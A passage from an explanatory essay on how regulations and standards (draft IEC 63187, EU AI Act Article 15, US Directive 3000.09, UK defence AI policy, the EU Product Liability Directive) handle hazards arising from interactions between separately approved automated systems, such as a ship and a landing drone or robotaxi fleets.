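Inge and Potiron identify the measure as a remaining problem. Because the standard will not prescribe a scheme, users need to know how to agree on one, and showing that workable schemes can be constructed will be "very important for adoption". There is some precedent in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance* (2023), which also leaves users to set their own integrity levels and provides an example. But it would take real projects, rather than a published standard, to show that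 a shipbuilder and its suppliers can keep one scheme consistent through several levels of contracts. Preferably, these would include a project in which two suppliers disagreed.

### What the draft covers about AI

The draft's introduction gives increasing automation and autonomy, with less reliance on human control, as one reason for a new approach. The introduction, scope and list of contents do not mention AI. The standard could still apply to a system with learned components, because it concerns what the system does, whatever technology it uses.

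*Putting importance into context* (Inge, Potiron and Machrouh, 2025) states that IEC 63187 does not explain how to implement an element with machine learning, so engineers have to use another standard for that. The paper works through an example of converting a measure of importance into the metrics of ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aviation. For the drone, this could turn a 4 on the navy's scale into a level of rigour for the neural network. The conversion would not address the cause of the hazard, because it would not lengthen the approach.

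The draft may also apply to the development of learned components through what it calls enabling systems, which support a system during its life without necessarily contributing to its function in operation. Potiron and Inge give compilers and design tools as examples. A simulator used to train the drone's neural network seems to fit the definition. Assessing the simulator would be a good opportunity to notice if it contained only ships that were already on a steady heading.

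Inge, Potiron and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of Human Factors into Complex System Safety*, want engineers to treat people as part of the architecture, not just as potential causes of failure. For example, an officer who saw two failed approaches could ask the bridge to hold its heading if the design gave the officer the necessary information and authority.

### Where the draft stands

IEC circulated the draft for vote on 5 September 2025, and voting closed on 28 November. A European catalogue entry for the draft records that the results went to the committee but does not give them. It lists the standard as unpublished, with a publication date of 4 April 2027. Serbia's standards institute lists no stage after the close of voting for IEC's project, and DIN's *Systems engineering* (2026), a German edition issued on 31 July 2026, still used the 2025 text.

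The publication date has slipped several times. In mid-2024, Inge and Potiron thought early 2026 was possible, and in December 2025 the human factors paper still gave 2026 as the expected year.

The standard's title has also become narrower. In 2024 the drafters proposed "Complex systems and defence programmes" and explained that the scope was not limited to defence. The draft for vote is called "Complex systems in defence programmes". A taxi company or a railway could still use it, but would have to explain to its suppliers why the contract includes a defence standard.

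### Resilience under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it has little overlap with the draft standard. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment, especially those caused by interaction with people or other systems. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this resilience, which may include redundancy, backup plans and fail-safe plans.

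Article 15 refers to other systems, so it covers interactions more explicitly than most of the functional safety standards do. But when every part works as intended, lawyers could dispute whether an interaction hazard is an error, a fault or an inconsistency. "Inconsistency" is probably the best fit for the Croydon voltage or for the ship and drone. Recital 75, which guides interpretation of the article but is not binding, adds "unexpected situations" to the list, a phrase closer to resilience in the wider sense.

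The same recital suggests that a system could safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur. Waymo's cars did roughly that in San Francisco. For a fleet, interrupting operation safely has to account for the effect of hundreds of interruptions at once, and the text does not make this explicit.

Article 15 also requires developers to address feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. A traffic controller that learned during operation could create a loop if it sent most vehicles down one street and then learned mainly from that street. The duty would not cover a line of cars with fixed cruise control, which has feedback but does not learn. It is less clear whether the duty covers a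 model that stays fixed between updates but learns from its own recordings at each update.

Article 15 does not apply directly to most automated cars. The Act leaves vehicles to separate type-approval law, although the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain new vehicle rules. Article 15 could therefore cover a city's traffic signals if they are controlled by machine learning, without directly covering most of the automated cars that respond to them.

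### Later dates and unfinished standards

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses, such as traffic management, and a year later to AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

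The delay was partly due to a lack of standards. The phrase "as resilient as possible" contains no number an engineer can test against, so the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for technical standards, originally by April 2025. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management. A separate document is to cover accuracy and robustness.

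*Safety Systems* (2026), the Safety Critical Systems Club's newsletter, reported in February on a speaker's concerns that the Act applies a framework designed for physical products to digital ones and that companies do not know which standards they will need. The speaker also mentioned the August 2026 deadline, which the amending law has since relaxed. The later dates give the committees more time, but how to measure resilience to another company's system remains unsettled.

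### Emergent behaviour in US and UK defence policy

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023), requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". The weapons must work as expected against opponents who adapt, and must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or ask its operator for more input.

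To find such behaviour, testers can vary the surroundings, add other machines and look for actions they cannot explain. The directive doesn't set a number of test runs or a pass mark, so the quality of this analysis depends on the testers and the officials who review their work. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before entering service.

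The directive requires regression tests after later software changes, and these tests should also reveal new operating states. This is a strong rule for a single weapon. But if the ship and an armed drone had separate software, a new autopilot on the ship would not change the drone's software. The drone's testers would need to treat the ship's new behaviour as a change in the drone's environment. The directive would not cover the unarmed cargo drone.

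The UK policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (Ministry of Defence, 2022), is broader and covers AI throughout defence. Its five principles do not use the term emergent behaviour, but they require people responsible for AI-enabled systems to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended harms, including those that arise as the systems learn, change or move to a new use. The ministry must also keep reviewing whether the systems perform reliably, particularly in new contexts. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, puts these principles into practice and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI.

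The UK's general safety rules add more about interactions. According to Inge, Gardner and Brooking, the ministry has long required safety cases, which a representative of the operator must endorse. They also state that a naval platform's safety case cannot rest only on the safety of its components. It must also show how the subsystems work together and avoid interfering with one another. For the cargo drone, this requirement is clearer than either country's policy on autonomy.

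### Who answers for the combination

The rules differ in whom the developers have to convince:

| Rules | Who provides the evidence | Who receives it | Who examines interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft IEC 63187-1 | Each supplier, about the objectives passed to it | The customer at the level above | The customer for the level where the systems meet |
| EU AI Act | The provider of a high-risk system | Often the provider itself, with documents available to authorities; an outside body in some cases | Each provider, for its own system |
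| US Directive 3000.09 | The military organisation developing the weapon | Testers, and senior officials for weapons that need special approval | The weapon's testers, if they include the other systems |
| UK defence safety rules | The acquisition team and the operator | The programme's senior owner or the person accountable for operation | Whoever is responsible for the platform's safety case |

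On the supply ship, the person who buys both products is also responsible for the ship, and can require one company to state the length of the approach and the other to state the length of the turn. Responsibility is less clear if the drone belongs to an allied navy and lands on the ship only occasionally, because each navy may have a complete safety case for its own equipment.

Public roads have no single customer. In the earlier example of five navigation services that overcorrected together, each company could show that its own service worked well. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems interact with others and, where relevant, to analyse interactions with other AI systems after release. If the navigation services counted as high-risk, each company might therefore write its own analysis and assume that the other four services stay as they are.

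Compensation law can assign responsibility after harm has occurred. The EU's revised *Product Liability Directive* (2024) applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Under it, courts assessing whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products used with it. This gives companies a reason to study likely combinations, but it does not make anyone responsible for testing them, and it helps less when nobody could have foreseen the effect.

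A city or road authority is often best placed to examine how the systems work together, but it may lack both the legal power to demand the companies' data and the engineers to analyse it. San Francisco could describe in detail what happened in the power cut, but a state regulator controlled the conditions for the taxi service. Every individual system can therefore be approved without anyone having approved the combination.

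### Goals and fixed limits

The draft standard and Article 15 mostly set goals. This suits new technology, because a rule about keeping the deck steady still makes sense if engineers replace the neural network. A prescriptive rule about camera resolution would soon be out of date, and the drone in the example would have met it.

Goals are harder to check. Inge, Gardner and Brooking, who work with safety cases, describe several faults in them. Consultants often write them after the design is complete, with little access to the manufacturer's information. Critics have found them long and impenetrable, and have warned of confirmation bias, in which the writer starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for evidence to support it. The freedom to choose a safety case's form and level of detail can also lead to wasted effort on minor equipment and missed problems in complex systems.

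California has a prescriptive rule for how robotaxi operators interact with emergency services: they must answer within 30 seconds. An inspector can check compliance by timing the responses, and the rule addresses a failure that delayed dispatchers during the power cut. However, a company could comply with staff who answer promptly but cannot move the car. The goal of not obstructing an ambulance also covers that case, but an inspector cannot easily confirm in advance that a company will meet it.

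Fixed limits also give regulators less to check when many companies are involved. Twenty separately approved systems form 190 pairs, and a twenty-first adds 20 more. If each system must meet a limit on how strongly it may react, regulators can check the 20 systems instead of the 190 pairs. Suppose a road authority allowed each of the navigation services to correct at most a tenth of any traffic imbalance per round. Up to 19 services could then operate together without causing growing swings in traffic, and none would need to know about the others.

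The limit would slow down a service working alone, which would need seven rounds to halve a jam it could otherwise halve in one. The limit could also fail if a new service used older data, because even a small correction can cause swings if it is delayed. The authority could write the rule only after somebody had understood the problem. The same applies to a limit on how much a car may amplify the braking of the car ahead.

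Goals therefore seem best for finding interaction hazards, and fixed limits for controlling those engineers already understand. On the supply ship, the goal of a safe landing led to the requirement that no approach begins before the deck is steady, which a tester can check in one afternoon. UK naval engineers are moving in this direction with Def Stan 02-904, which requires measurable performance for safety-critical items on surface ships. Where no customer buys the whole system, a public authority would have to set the limits, and it would need incident data from all the companies to know when a limit no longer works.
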